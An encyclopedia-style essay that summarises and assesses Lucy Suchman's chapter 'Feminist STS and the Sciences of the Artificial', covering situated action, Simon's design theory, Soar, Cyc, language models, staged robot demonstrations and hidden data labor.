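# Lucy Suchman's "Feminist STS and the Sciences of the Artificial" (2008)

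## What the chapter is and what it argues against

"Feminist STS and the Sciences of the Artificial" is a review essay by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman on feminist research into artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and the joining of human bodies with machines. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) study science and technology as social and material practices, in effect by watching what people in laboratories, offices and clinics do, and with what equipment. The essay fills pages 139 to 163 of the third *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*, from the MIT Press. It is usually dated 2008, but Lancaster University's repository gives the year as 2007, with a note that all the book's chapters were anonymously refereed. Katrin M. Kämpf's German translation appeared in the journal GENDER in 2019 as *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften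 vom Künstlichen*.

Suchman took the phrase "the sciences of the artificial" from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and wrote the chapter largely against his way of thinking. Simon wanted a general science of designed things, with the human mind among its subjects. Suchman thinks this project and much of the AI that grew up around it rest on a picture of "the human" that their builders never examined.

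### Plans and situated action

Suchman's quarrel with that picture began with a photocopier. She came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a doctoral student in 1979 and stayed for about twenty years. Xerox had just launched a large copier with many features. Xerox advertised that the user need only press a green button, but customers found the machine too complicated. As Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, her 2007 return to the subject, some of her colleagues set out to design an "intelligent, interactive" system to coach people through using the copier. They relied on the planning model of action, then standard in AI research. On this model, a person acts by forming a goal, planning how to reach it and carrying out the plan, so a machine that has the right plans can tell what the user is doing and respond.

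Suchman filmed people, including eminent computer scientists, trying to use the copier with the prototype's help. The problem she found was that the machine registered a user's action only if the action changed the machine's state. It had no access to anything else that a human coach standing at the copier could have seen or heard.

The study became her doctoral thesis, Suchman (1985), *Plans and Situated Actions*, which Cambridge University Press published as a book in 1987. In it she opposed the planning model with an account she called situated action, because "the course of action depends in essential ways upon the action's circumstances". For example, people who set out for work know where they are heading, but so much depends on the particular day that they generally do not work out the alternative courses of action and their consequences beforehand. They consider a side road only when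 they find a street blocked. Afterwards they can describe the trip as a series of steps toward a goal, as if they had followed a plan. Suchman argues that such descriptions reflect how people analyse action more than how they produce it.

Suchman regards planning as a kind of situated action, in that people make plans in particular circumstances and use them in others. Alison Adam, the historian of science whose study of AI projects Suchman reviews at length in the chapter, took her to mean that people do not plan, and Suchman corrects her in a footnote. Suchman's thesis had already compared plans to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have the terrain in view as well. Plans are sketchy for the same reason, and they are still useful if the person using one keeps working out how it corresponds to what is in front of them. Suchman does deny that a plan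 contains the structure of the action, and that a machine equipped with the plan would therefore have what it needs.

Simon took the stronger reading. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) attributed the claim that planning and representation are "irrelevant in everyday human activity" to a loose group of writers that included Suchman, though they acknowledged that not all of them held every part of the position. They replied that symbol systems (programs that store and rearrange patterns representing things in the world) can act on a plan, act without one, or alternate between perceiving, thinking and responding. This is a good answer to the view that people never plan, but a weaker one to Suchman, who objected that designers substitute a representation of the circumstances for the circumstances themselves.

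Suchman is partly to blame for the misreading. The thesis opens with a European navigator, who charts a course and keeps to it, and a navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk, who sets off toward an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars. Suchman then declares that the essential nature of situated action, "however planned or unplanned", is Trukese. A hurried reader will skip that four-word qualification, and the 2007 edition adds footnotes on wordings that had caused similar misreadings.

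### Feminist STS and the cyborg

In her early work, Suchman studied how people come to understand one another from moment to moment, but wrote little about who those people were. She told the sociologist Ana Gross (Gross and Suchman 2021, *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross*) that she had not identified as a feminist in the 1970s or even the 1980s, and that the work of Judith Butler and Donna Haraway resonated most with her own. When she moved from PARC to Lancaster University, she joined a sociology department where colleagues worked on STS, feminist theory and gender studies together. She had earlier set social interaction against the lone reasoner of cognitive science. By the time of the handbook chapter, she was also asking which particular people that reasoner resembled.

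Feminist STS is STS informed by feminist theory. Its practitioners start from pairs of opposites that modern science treats as basic: subject and object, human and nonhuman, nature and culture. Suchman observes that the first term in each pair is usually the standard by which people define and judge the second. Feminist scholars developed this analysis most thoroughly for sex and gender, then applied it to other divisions. They ask what people repeatedly do in everyday life that keeps a division in place, and how it affects those on either side. Following the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed, Suchman asks which differences matter in the case at hand, a question nobody can answer once and for all.

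Suchman does not treat feminist STS as a separate discipline, and she includes both studies that draw on feminist theory and studies that, in her reading, only echo it. For lack of space, she leaves out artificial life, computer-mediated communication, and reproductive and biological technologies. The review is therefore selective, and the works in it agree partly because of how she chose them.

The chapter's best-known figure, the cyborg, comes from Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. The word, which means a being that is part organism and part machine, came out of mid-twentieth-century cybernetics and the US-Soviet space race. By the 1980s, as Suchman explains in *Agencies in Technology Design*, film and science fiction had helped to make the cyborg an icon of masculine and military projects. Haraway proposed in 1985 that feminists reclaim it, rather than reject it, as an image of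 what close couplings between people and machines might make possible. Her condition was that anyone who studies such couplings keep attending to the labor that makes them work, because when that labor is overlooked, the people disappear from view and the machine begins to look magical.

Haraway's wider idea is figuration. A figure is a cultural image that a technology embodies and so makes real. The coaching system at PARC is an example. Its designers imagined the user as someone carrying out a plan and wrote that image into the program, so real users had to deal with a machine that could respond to them only as planners. To refigure something is to change both the image and the arrangement of people and equipment. This is why Suchman cares about how AI research papers depict humans.

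### Simon's case for a science of the artificial

Simon deserves a hearing first. He was a computer scientist, psychologist, economist and theorist of management, and he had met the same difficulty in all of these fields. Natural science describes how things must be. A company, a bridge or a clock could have been otherwise, since people made it to serve a purpose and would have made it differently for another. How can anyone state general truths about such things? Simon (1996), in the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a book he first published in 1969, gave four marks of the artificial:

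- Human beings put artificial things together, though not always with full forethought.
- Artificial things may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking their reality in some respect.
- People can characterize them by functions, goals and adaptation.
- People often discuss them, above all when designing them, in terms of how they ought to be as well as how they are.

Simon's central idea was to treat an artifact as an interface between an "inner" environment (its own substance and organization) and an "outer" one (the surroundings it works in). An artifact serves its purpose when the two fit. A sundial tells the time in Phoenix but not in the Arctic winter. A ship's chronometer has to keep time while the ship pitches, so its maker insulates the mechanism from the motion.

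The division saves a great deal of work, because someone who knows a system's goal and surroundings can often predict its behavior while knowing almost nothing about its insides. Economists do this when they predict how a profit-seeking firm will change its prices after a new sales tax. The insides become visible when a system reaches its limits, as when overloading a bridge shows how much its materials can bear. Simon found his general truths in the ways that systems fail to adapt perfectly, and he applied the same reasoning to thought. In his view, a person pursues goals in an environment, and psychology mainly has to discover the limits of the machinery inside.

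### Suchman's four contrasts

Suchman sets feminist STS against this framework at four points.

The first is the line between nature and artifice. As Suchman reads him, Simon began by opposing the two and then modelled a science of the artificial on the methods he thought basic to natural science. The scholars she reviews regard the boundary as something people have made through particular practices at particular times. Simon is closer to these scholars on this point than her summary suggests. He insisted that artifacts "are not apart from nature" and thought a plowed field no more and no less natural than an asphalted street. But he did not ask how people came to draw the line or what effects drawing it has, which is what Suchman wants to study.

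Her second contrast concerns inner and outer environments. Simon separates them and then rejoins them through function, while Suchman asks how the boundary between a thing and its surroundings comes about on a given occasion, and with what effects. In fairness to Simon, he claimed only that the division is convenient, and wrote that the analysis of an airplane or a bird does not strictly need it. The division is plainly convenient for a chronometer, and nothing in Suchman's argument counts against that. The copier is a harder case because its designers had to decide in advance which parts of the situation would count as input, and that decision excluded most of what was happening between the person and the machine. When a system's surroundings consist largely of people who interpret it as it responds to them, it is much less clear that an analyst can fix the boundary before studying the behavior.

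Third, Simon treats information as a foundation, whereas the scholars Suchman gathers treat it as an idea with a history. Simon's research group preferred the phrase "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern whose physical makeup is irrelevant to its role in behavior, so vacuum tubes, integrated circuits and, presumably, neurons can all carry the same thought. This assumption let psychologists test theories of thinking by running programs. Suchman points to historians of computing, including N. Katherine Hayles and Paul Edwards, who have traced how accounts of thinking came to leave out bodies and lived experience as the assumption took hold. Their histories show that researchers chose the assumption and some of what they gave up for it, but a history cannot establish whether the assumption is false.

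The last contrast matters most for the rest of the chapter. Simon's central subject is "man", and Suchman describes the task of feminist STS as undoing that figure and the arrangements it helps to keep in place. Simon said in a footnote that he used "man" for both sexes equally, but her objection would still apply if he had chosen another noun. She objects to what one may call the universal knower, a model of the human that leaves out who is doing the knowing and from what position. Simon's own text illustrates this. He wrote that symbols make up most of what matters in the surroundings of "the white-collared ones", a group in which he included himself and most of his readers. He names this group in passing, half as a joke, and goes on to a psychology of human thinking in general.

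### AI as evidence about its makers

Suchman's interest in AI follows from this last point. In the English text, as excerpted in the blog post *Suchman Feminist STS and the Sciences of the Artificial* (2013), she calls the project of the humanlike machine "a powerful disclosing agent for specific cultural assumptions" about human nature. She looks to AI for these assumptions, not for a science of the human. People who try to build a humanlike machine have to decide what a human is, and others can inspect those decisions in the code and hardware.

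The chapter examines the assumptions of Simon and his successors more than it forecasts what AI can do. A program may perform brilliantly and still embody a narrow idea of the person, or it may fail for reasons unrelated to its makers' assumptions. Suchman told Gross that she had been careful from the start not to argue about the essential nature of humans and machines. But she does make claims that new machines could disprove. In the same interview she said that AI systems operate in open human settings only where people have re-engineered those settings into closed ones, and that she kept watching for a development that would change her mind but had not yet seen one. That claim has to be checked against machines as they improve, and her reading of Simon and his successors against their texts and designs.

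Suchman first discusses humanlike machines, including expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge), robots and software agents, with Adam's study as her main guide. She then turns to mixtures of human and machine, with the cyborg as their emblem and cases that include prostheses and medical imaging. Next she moves from the single augmented body to what she calls sociomaterial assemblages, arrangements of people and things that can do together what none of them does alone. She draws on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad for a theory of how separate persons and objects emerge from such arrangements. She closes by considering on what terms feminist scholars and the builders of these technologies might criticize one another's work and still benefit from the exchange.

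## Whose knowledge AI systems were built to model

Suchman relies mainly on Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) for her account of the assumptions behind AI. Adam, who had spent some twenty years in computing, in practice and in universities, examined what the builders of AI projects took for granted and what they left out. She found that they left out any particular knower, someone with a body, a history and a place among other people. Her main evidence comes from Soar, a general model of how people think, and Cyc, a store of what they know.

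### Soar and its experimental subjects

Soar stands for "State, Operator, and Result". Allen Newell, Simon's longtime collaborator, started the project in the 1980s to implement ideas from *Human Problem Solving*, his 1972 book with Simon. In their theory, a person solving a problem starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, and applies an operator, such as a legal move, which results in a new state. The person solves the problem by searching through possible states for one that meets the goal. Newell and Simon offered this as a general psychology of information processing.

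Adam examined the experiments behind the theory. Newell and Simon had not specified who their subjects were, since they did not think it mattered. Adam concluded from a close reading that all of them seem to have been men, and most of them students at Carnegie Mellon University. They worked on formal logic, chess and cryptarithmetic (sums in which letters stand for digits). In the passage that Suchman quotes, Adam says that a few technically trained young men, possibly middle-class and possibly white, doing very unnatural tasks at one American university, supplied the basis for Soar and for much of symbolic AI. Cognitive scientists nonetheless took the book to have shown that all intelligent behavior is a search toward a goal. Newell then based his *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) on Soar. His students later made more modest claims for Soar and developed it into a programming language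 and a framework for AI applications.

None of this refutes the theory. A physiologist who measures reflexes only in medical students may still learn how everyone's reflexes work. A narrow sample matters when people might differ in the respect under study, and Adam reasonably concludes only that those who call the theory universal have to show that the details are irrelevant. Simon did call it universal, and as late as 1993 he and Vera described the ability to process symbols as the "necessary and sufficient condition for behaving intelligently". By then they could point to 35 years of programs that simulated human thinking in many fields, so their case no longer rested on the students of 1972. But even if a program matches how some people do a task, other people may do it differently.

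The choice of tasks is arguably a bigger problem than the choice of students. Logic, chess and cryptarithmetic all have a starting position, a set of permitted moves and a recognizable end, so anyone who solves them will look like someone searching through states. Testing more varied subjects on the same puzzles would not have exposed this. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had made a similar complaint, that such research assumes the problem is already well defined. Vera and Simon replied that some symbolic programs already revised their own description of a problem as they worked.

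Suchman's photocopier study also complicates the feminist reading. Its best-known video shows two men failing to get their copies, and one of them was Newell. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, says that the result can look like deliberate comedy. If the planning model failed for Newell, its designers had misdescribed him too, rather than simply modelling people like him and forgetting everyone else. Adam charges that AI researchers passed off a model of a few people as a model of all. The copier study instead supports the charge that the model fitted nobody, and it does not show that women or less educated users fared any worse.

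### The exchange with Vera and Simon

In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* devoted a special issue to situated action. Vera and Simon opened the debate with an article that Suchman, among others, had read in draft. They argued that situated action and symbolic models do not conflict. For example, a driver who follows a bend seems to act without thinking. On their account, the driver's visual system encodes the scene as a symbol for "road curves left", a stored rule links that symbol to one for "turn left", and the second symbol sets the muscles going. The driver is unaware of most of these steps, but they may still be symbolic. Vera and Simon accused their opponents of confusing the question of whether people are aware of such steps with the question of whether the steps are symbolic.

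Vera and Simon also criticized one of Suchman's examples. She had written that canoeists plan a course through rapids, but that once in the water "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. They thought any experienced canoeist would find this absurd. They said a good plan is a rough path together with ways of recovering from deviations. The canoeist first dodges a rock and then heads back toward the path. In their view, the plan's greatest merit is that it reduces the number of emergencies.

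Suchman (1993) replied in the five-page *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. She has since described it as an attempt to correct the misreading of her view of plans. Duguid takes her side and argues that AI theorists made situated action easy to refute by casting it as an alternative to planning. He belonged to the same Palo Alto circle as Suchman and is not neutral, but he is right about her general position. Vera and Simon had a point about the canoe, though, because Suchman did use the word "abandon", and their account of what a plan does in rapids is better than hers.

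A deeper disagreement was about what a symbol is. Vera and Simon allowed that a single neuron's activation could be one. By that definition, almost anything that responds selectively to its surroundings is a symbol system, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view. In *A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, another reply in the same volume, William Clancey said that researchers on situated cognition reject the idea that brain structures are similar in kind to the symbols people create. If these researchers are right, a program might reproduce what a person does through a different process from the one the person uses.

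Vera and Simon's remarks on society are the most revealing part of the exchange for Adam's question. They agreed that all human behavior is social, but added that this makes no special difference to many simulations, provided the program has the simulated person's relevant knowledge. They treated how the person acquired that knowledge as a separate inquiry. Their example is KEKADA, a program that reproduced several months of experiments by "the biochemist Krebs (actually, Krebs and his doctoral student)". The simulation combines two people into one scientist, and the description mentions the student only in parentheses. This may be harmless for studying the steps of a discovery, but it leaves out who knew what, which is what Adam wants to ask. The condition that the program have the relevant knowledge is also important, because somebody has to supply that knowledge.

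### Cyc and common sense

In the 1980s and 1990s, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues tried to give AI systems common sense through Cyc, a ten-year project that American companies funded through a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Expert systems of the time were "brittle", meaning that they worked within a narrow specialty and failed outside it. Lenat thought that people are flexible because their brains hold an enormous stock of relevant knowledge, most of it too ordinary to mention. In his view, neither a general method of reasoning, such as Newell was looking for, nor a specialist's knowledge could replace it. So his team set out to build an encyclopedic database of explicit common-sense propositions that future expert systems could draw on.

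To write such propositions, the team first had to decide what kinds of objects exist, a task they called ontological engineering. Suchman finds the resulting collection specific to one culture and hopelessly ad hoc, with new objects added whenever someone needed them. Adam argues that Cyc, like Soar, assumed a generalized knower. The database was supposed to hold what everyone knows, but its implicit models were the dictionary and the encyclopedia. Suchman writes that the project's end point "receded indefinitely into a future horizon".

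Someone who builds a program to advise on engine repairs can leave out weddings and the weather because they are irrelevant to its purpose. Lenat's team could not rule anything out this way, because their database had to serve uses that nobody had yet thought of. Suchman also objects on grounds drawn from ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. Ethnomethodologists treat shared knowledge as something people achieve as they deal with one another. For example, two colleagues who agree to meet "after lunch" settle what that means as the day goes on. If much of common sense is like this, no finished list of propositions could contain it.

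### What experts could not report

Builders of expert systems had a smaller job, since they needed the knowledge of only one specialist at a time. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed them at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They gathered this knowledge mainly through interviews, a task they called knowledge acquisition. They described it as extracting raw knowledge from the expert's head, refining it and transferring the product to the machine. Extraction was the notorious bottleneck, and they tried to automate it because they saw the problem as one of efficiency.

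Forsythe thought the problem began with the metaphor, which implies that knowledge sits in the head in a stable form, that the expert can retrieve and report it on request, and that others can then apply it directly. But experts use knowledge in their work that never comes out in an interview. The account also left out the many other practitioners whose work a science needs, whom nobody interviewed, and the knowledge engineers themselves. From the first day, the engineers selected and translated what they heard, and their choices then passed for the expert's knowledge.

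Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, had reached a similar view of expertise by studying how scientists repeat one another's experiments. An experimenter may follow every published step and still fail, because part of the skill is tacit. People acquire it through bodily practice and cannot write all of it down. Collins applied this argument to expert systems, whose builders relied on "knowing that" at the expense of "knowing how".

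Suchman values Collins's work and says feminist scholars found much in it to use, but she complains that he steadfastly refuses to deal with gender and power. Adam more precisely criticizes Collins for writing about what "everyone knows" as if every reader were like himself, a habit he might have noticed in the AI researchers he criticizes. Philosophers analyse statements of the form "S knows that p", and feminist philosophers of knowledge want to ask who S is. Collins can fairly answer that his argument does not depend on who S is, since tacit skill cannot be reduced to rules whoever has it. But the question does matter when a laboratory decides whom to interview about their skills.

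### What language models change

Language models make it possible to test these arguments in a way Suchman could not in 2008. A model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and people then adjust its behavior by rating and correcting its answers. Nobody has to enter the fact that a wet dog will soak the sofa. Writers take it for granted in stories, complaints and cleaning advice, and a model that has learned it predicts such text better. In this way, models have acquired much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's builders entered by hand, and people use them for purposes nobody listed beforehand.

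This is evidence against Adam's claim that Cyc stalled because of its generalized knower. The builders of language models did not specify a knower either, and their systems did not stall. A more likely cause is Cyc's method, which required Lenat's team to decide item by item what exists and what is worth stating. Forsythe's and Collins's arguments also look weaker if one reads them as setting a limit on machines. Knowledge that experts cannot put into words for an interviewer may still leave traces in what they write while they work, and a model can learn from those traces. But success with text does not show that a model could do manual work, such as running an experiment at the bench.

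Modeling everyday knowledge became feasible once researchers stopped asking for rules and defining objects in advance. This gives some support to Forsythe and Suchman, who had criticized roughly those practices in the older approach. Simon's defenders could reply that a neural network is also a symbol system, because he and Vera defined symbols so broadly, but that would defend only the hypothesis and not the research program of writing the symbols down.

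Adam's question about S is still open, and in one respect has become harder to answer. A critic could ask Cyc's builders why they had included one object and not another, but with a language model there is often no such decision to examine. Its training text comes disproportionately from people who write a lot and whose writing ends up in digital form. People who write little appear mainly in other people's descriptions of them. More text from the same sources will not fix this, just as another thousand Carnegie Mellon students would not have made Newell and Simon's sample representative. If someone asks a model how to address a teacher politely, without saying where, any single answer will suit some places better than others.

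Researchers can measure how far a model leans, and toward whom, by putting the same survey questions to the model and to samples of people in many countries and comparing the answers. National averages would not be enough to address Adam's concern, because a model might match a country's average quite well while matching its educated men far better than anyone else there.

### Machines that converse

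Suchman's doubts about machines concerned conversation more than stored knowledge. In March 1986 she gave a talk on the subject to conversation analysts in Santa Barbara. She published the talk with a new afterword in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021).

Suchman starts from ELIZA, a family of programs that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to anecdote, some people typed messages to ELIZA for a while believing they had reached a colleague. Suchman explains this by what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel called the documentary method of interpretation, in which people treat what they are told as evidence of a sensible underlying pattern and supply the sense themselves. Weizenbaum had noticed that ELIZA was limited because it worked by concealing that it did not understand, whereas a real conversation partner has to reveal a misunderstanding so that the other person can correct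 it.

Suchman found the same limit in the copier, which received its users' actions only "through a pin-hole". She set out her transcripts in four columns, two for the user and two for the machine, and compared them to locate the points of confusion. Neither side could reliably detect and repair a misunderstanding. Doctors and patients are also unequal, but they can always fall back on ordinary conversation, which a user and a copier could not do.

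In the 2021 afterword, Suchman wrote that her argument still held. Larger networks, more data and faster processing had advanced computing, she said, but there had been "notably little progress" toward systems that could take part in social interaction. That judgment has not lasted. Current language models can hold long conversations, ask what a user meant and revise an answer when the user objects, which is much of what Weizenbaum said ELIZA lacked. They are worse at revealing misunderstandings the user has not noticed, because a fluent answer looks much the same whether or not it is right.

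Suchman's argument from principle was that every plan presupposes abilities that nobody can fully specify. This may well be true, but the builders of language models do not specify those abilities. They train a system and find out afterwards what it can do, so an objection to programs that run on plans does not apply to it. Duguid also failed to anticipate a change of method. In 2012 he gave natural language processing as an example of a problem that stubbornly resisted faster computers, perhaps because researchers had misconceived it. Faster computers helped a great deal once researchers changed their method.

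The point about users has held up better. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, which follows Suchman's lead, traces how people have made sense of interactively presented nonsense, from divination and horoscopes through ELIZA to large language models. When a user finds a model's reply apt, that is partly because of how the user interpreted it, though the model may have contributed too. A conversation that feels successful is therefore poor evidence of how much each side understood.

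Suchman also added a footnote to her 1986 description of Turing's test of machine intelligence. She had described the test in the usual way, with a questioner who tries to tell a machine from "another human being". In the footnote, she points out that this standard account "misses the crucial dimension of gender", because Turing's game began with a man and a woman, and the questioner had to work out which was which.

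## The human work and staging behind machines that seem autonomous

Suchman asks whose work keeps a machine going as well as whose knowledge it holds. She took up both questions in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, a keynote paper on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user without waiting for each command. She argued that AI researchers make a "deeply conservative" assumption that the model human is a rational, autonomous individual, and that people who talk about information technology tend to erase the human labor of producing, installing and maintaining it. Suchman wrote the paper for a conference in Barcelona on 12–14 December 2002, and it appears in the proceedings, IFIP WG 8.2's *Global and Organizational Discourse about Information Technology* (2002), though she later cited it as a 2003 publication.

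Suchman's symbol for the software agent is Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, who brings Bertie Wooster his tea exactly as he likes it. She found the same ideal in a 2001 *Scientific American* article by Tim Berners-Lee and his coauthors. In it, a brother and sister have to get their mother to a series of physical therapy sessions. The sister's agent finds well-rated providers within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, then looks for appointments that fit the family's calendars. Suchman noticed that such an agent has to work out its employer's wishes and act on them unprompted, yet have no wishes of its own. Management theorists already knew this problem from human agents, who represent others less reliably when they are freer to pursue their own interests.

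Suchman illustrated the labor that such scenarios omit with a photograph that Hayles had discussed. It shows the 1953 meeting of the Macy Conferences, where researchers worked out the ideas of cybernetics. Janet Freed, the conference assistant and transcriptionist, sits with her back to the camera, reaching toward a machine. Hayles imagines a man who tells Miss Freed to take a letter, leaves to catch a plane and comes back to find the letter ready to sign. As far as he can see, he spoke and a letter appeared. In Suchman's view, software agents put many more people in his position, while growing numbers of workers keep the services running out of sight. She gave no figures for that growth.

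### Servants and appliances

In the handbook chapter, Suchman develops both charges mostly through other scholars' studies. Collins observed that "machine-like" actions are as likely to be given to people as to machines. Suchman asks which people have had to perform them, and takes her answer from Alexandra Chasin's 1995 work on how modern robotics equates women, servants and machines.

Chasin argued that people who picture a machine as a servant keep the line between themselves and those who serve them, but blur the line between servants and machines. A human servant does not fit this picture well, because she is a person like the inventor, yet the inventor counts her among the things that make life easier. Domestic work is also easy to overlook, because it takes place inside the home and sustains people instead of making a product. Most domestic workers are women who badly need a job and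 whom better-off people treat as outsiders. When a company sells a "labor-saving" device as a willing servant, buyers lose sight of the programmers behind it and of the workers, often in poor countries, who make its chips.

Developers such as the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks expected smart machines to take over service work. Suchman thought it more likely that people would go on doing it. She cites Chasin's observation that the number of domestic workers rose along with the number of electronic household appliances during and after the Reagan and Bush presidencies, while the middle class shrank. This is weak support for her prediction, because affluent households can pay for more of both, and the two totals could rise together even if every appliance saved some labor.

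Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) gives the forecast a firmer basis. Cowan, a historian of technology, found that household appliances depended on human work and created new kinds of it. A washing machine does the scrubbing, for example, but someone still has to sort, load and fold, and may do so more often once washing is easy. Machines may still change the total amount of work and who does it, as when a laundress loses her job and her former employer takes on a new chore.

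### A body in a prepared world

Brooks had also rejected the idea of a disembodied reasoner that Suchman and Adam criticized. In the 1980s he founded situated robotics, which builds intelligence from a body's perception and movement instead of from stored symbols. He argued that researchers could not model thinking separately from perception and the control of movement. In *Moving Android*, Alač (2009) quotes a passage in which he and a coauthor describe newer approaches on which "intelligence cannot be separated from the subjective experience of a body".

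Adam welcomed this as a clear acknowledgment that having a body affects what one knows. Sarah Kember, who covers neighboring research in *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003), saw it as a radical alternative to simulations that treat life as software. She valued the move away from a self-contained agent toward autopoiesis. That idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined an organism through its interactions with its environment.

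Suchman was less impressed because, in her reading, the roboticists brought in the body when the mind turned out to need one. They were still trying to explain thinking, and they treated the body as its support. They also assumed that the world exists before the robot and apart from it. Adam's own reservation was that Brooks's work produced an individual with a body in a physical environment but no place among other people.

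Suchman's most testable claim is that roboticists found it extraordinarily hard to build even this limited kind of robot without also building a "world" for it that supplies the stimuli they expected and permits only suitable responses. She thinks roboticists always need one more stipulation about bodies and surroundings, just as Lenat's team always needed one more proposition. People also depend on stairs, door handles and street signs that other people made to suit them, so a prepared world does not by itself count against a robot. Her argument depends on how much preparation a robot needs and on whether its builders mention it.

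Morana Alač watched some of this preparation at a university laboratory in Japan. The researchers had spread cameras and microphones around the room and described their robot as unified with its environment. To design a movement for an android, they set values from 0 to 255 for 42 air-powered actuators in its upper body. They used their own bodies to work out the movement, gesturing to one another and trying to get a feel for what the machine could do. Alač concludes that the android acquired its body through the researchers' own, and that being situated involves more than sensing one's surroundings and responding to them.

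### Cog, Kismet and the demonstration video

In her keynote, Suchman examined emotion and sociability through the Woggles, cartoon creatures in a program by Joseph Bates. When a Woggle entered a state labeled "sadness", it moped, with slacker muscles, shorter jumps and slower movements. Bates borrowed these techniques from Disney's animators, who claimed only to create an illusion of life. He went further and wrote that his Woggles had "strong internal emotional states", but he also wrote that an angry Woggle created "an analog of anger". Suchman asks why a creature with real emotional reactions would produce only an analog.

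Suchman has similar doubts about two robots that became famous in the 1990s, Cog and Kismet. Cynthia Breazeal, a doctoral student of Brooks's, did much of the work on both at MIT's AI laboratory. Cog was a humanoid torso with a vision system linked to mechanical arms and hands, and its makers presented it as a step toward handling objects and dealing with people in a humanlike way. Kismet was a head with expressive, cartoonlike features. It moved its face and made sounds in response to input from its cameras and microphones.

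Most people knew these robots only from publicity. Photographs showed Cog from the waist up, so that it seemed to stand freely, although it could not move around. The laboratory's website offered videos of Kismet "interacting" with Breazeal and a few other selected people. Suchman places these videos between documentary film and the engineer's demo. A narrator tells viewers what to see, and the recording plays the same way every time. She compares the effect to the "ethnographic present", the anthropologist's habit of writing "they do" about something people did during one visit. Viewers conclude that the robot has a lasting, repeatable ability that is still developing, as a living creature's would be.

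A video is good evidence that a robot did something at least once, but viewers cannot learn from it how many attempts failed or how the robot would respond to a stranger. Suchman argues that nobody could tell from the videos of Kismet whether the robot did badly outside them, and she does not show in the chapter that it did.

### Outside the frame

Someone has to be present while researchers prepare a demonstration to find out what it leaves out. For *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, Xu and Hauser (2024) did a year of fieldwork in an American university laboratory, making 45 visits of two to five hours each and interviewing seven key members of its projects. They followed two robots, a humanoid they call Dra and a chair-shaped machine for moving hospital patients.

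The robot Dra hung from a ceiling tether in case it fell. While it practiced putting a hammer-like object in a box, one researcher braced its heels with his feet and another held its body. Dra's reach was short, so the team marked the floor and table with bright tape to put the robot and the object in the same places every time. This setup is close to what Suchman meant by a world prepared in advance.

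The team also made a video of Dra cooking instant ramen. In it, the robot stands alone, puts a pot on the burner, adds noodles and seasoning, stirs, and serves the result to a person, and a caption reads "Good humanoid!" An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled Dra's movements, but the researchers kept the operator, the tether and the cables out of the shot. They had opened the noodle packet beforehand and replaced the foil seasoning sachet, which Dra's grippers could not easily handle, with a plastic bottle. They also poured the water themselves, because a spill might have damaged the robot.

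The team called the video a "VR teleoperation demo" in its title, and an overlay showed how much they had sped up the footage, so they did not lie about any of this. Xu and Hauser interpret the team's stepping out of the frame as a form of care, comparable to nursing, that lets the robot show what it is becoming. Their account of roboticists is more sympathetic than Suchman's, and it explains why people would hide their own skilled work without being ordered to. But a viewer who misses the title will still overestimate Dra, whatever the researchers' motives.

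Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 essay that draws on the same fieldwork, describes a public case with less disclosure. At a technology conference, a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug, and it embraced him. An operator hidden behind the stage controlled every movement with a headset and a remote. At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one humanoid around the course. Two supported the frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered. The camera operator stayed close to the team but filmed only the robot.

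The Just Tech essay concludes that the machine autonomy in the headlines is a performance and "not a real feature". This is fair to the robot's hug, but goes too far for Waymo's self-driving cars, another of the essay's examples. Early in 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, help when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. The hugging robot did nothing without its operator, whereas a Waymo car does most of its driving without one. The car's autonomy depends on how often it needs help and what would happen if no help came, and a company can measure both. The senators still had good reason to ask about the operators. A Waymo car had struck a child near a school a few weeks earlier, and it is harder to establish who is responsible for a crash when few people know the operators exist.

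In a study of a care robot, Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) describes autonomy as something that people and machines in a particular arrangement work toward, negotiate and sometimes achieve. This description fits the evidence better because it allows that some machines become autonomous.

### Data workers and surrogate humans

Language models and image generators also depend on work that users seldom see. Workers label pictures, transcribe speech and screen out violent or abusive material, often for online platforms that pay by the task. Posada (2026), in *Platform Extractivism*, used several research methods to study three such platforms in Venezuela. He argues that the platforms extract value from people whose weak position goes back to colonial inequalities between countries, and that AI is therefore neither artificial nor autonomous.

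Some scholars call this arrangement heteromation, meaning that a system presented as automatic runs on the labor of others. Ekbia, Nardi and Sabanovic (2015), in *On the Margins of the Machine*, applied the term to robots and found that both news coverage and academic writing left out the robots' human helpers. David Nemer and his coauthor extend the term to AI in general, writing that the labor of crowdworkers and content moderators "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, 2025).

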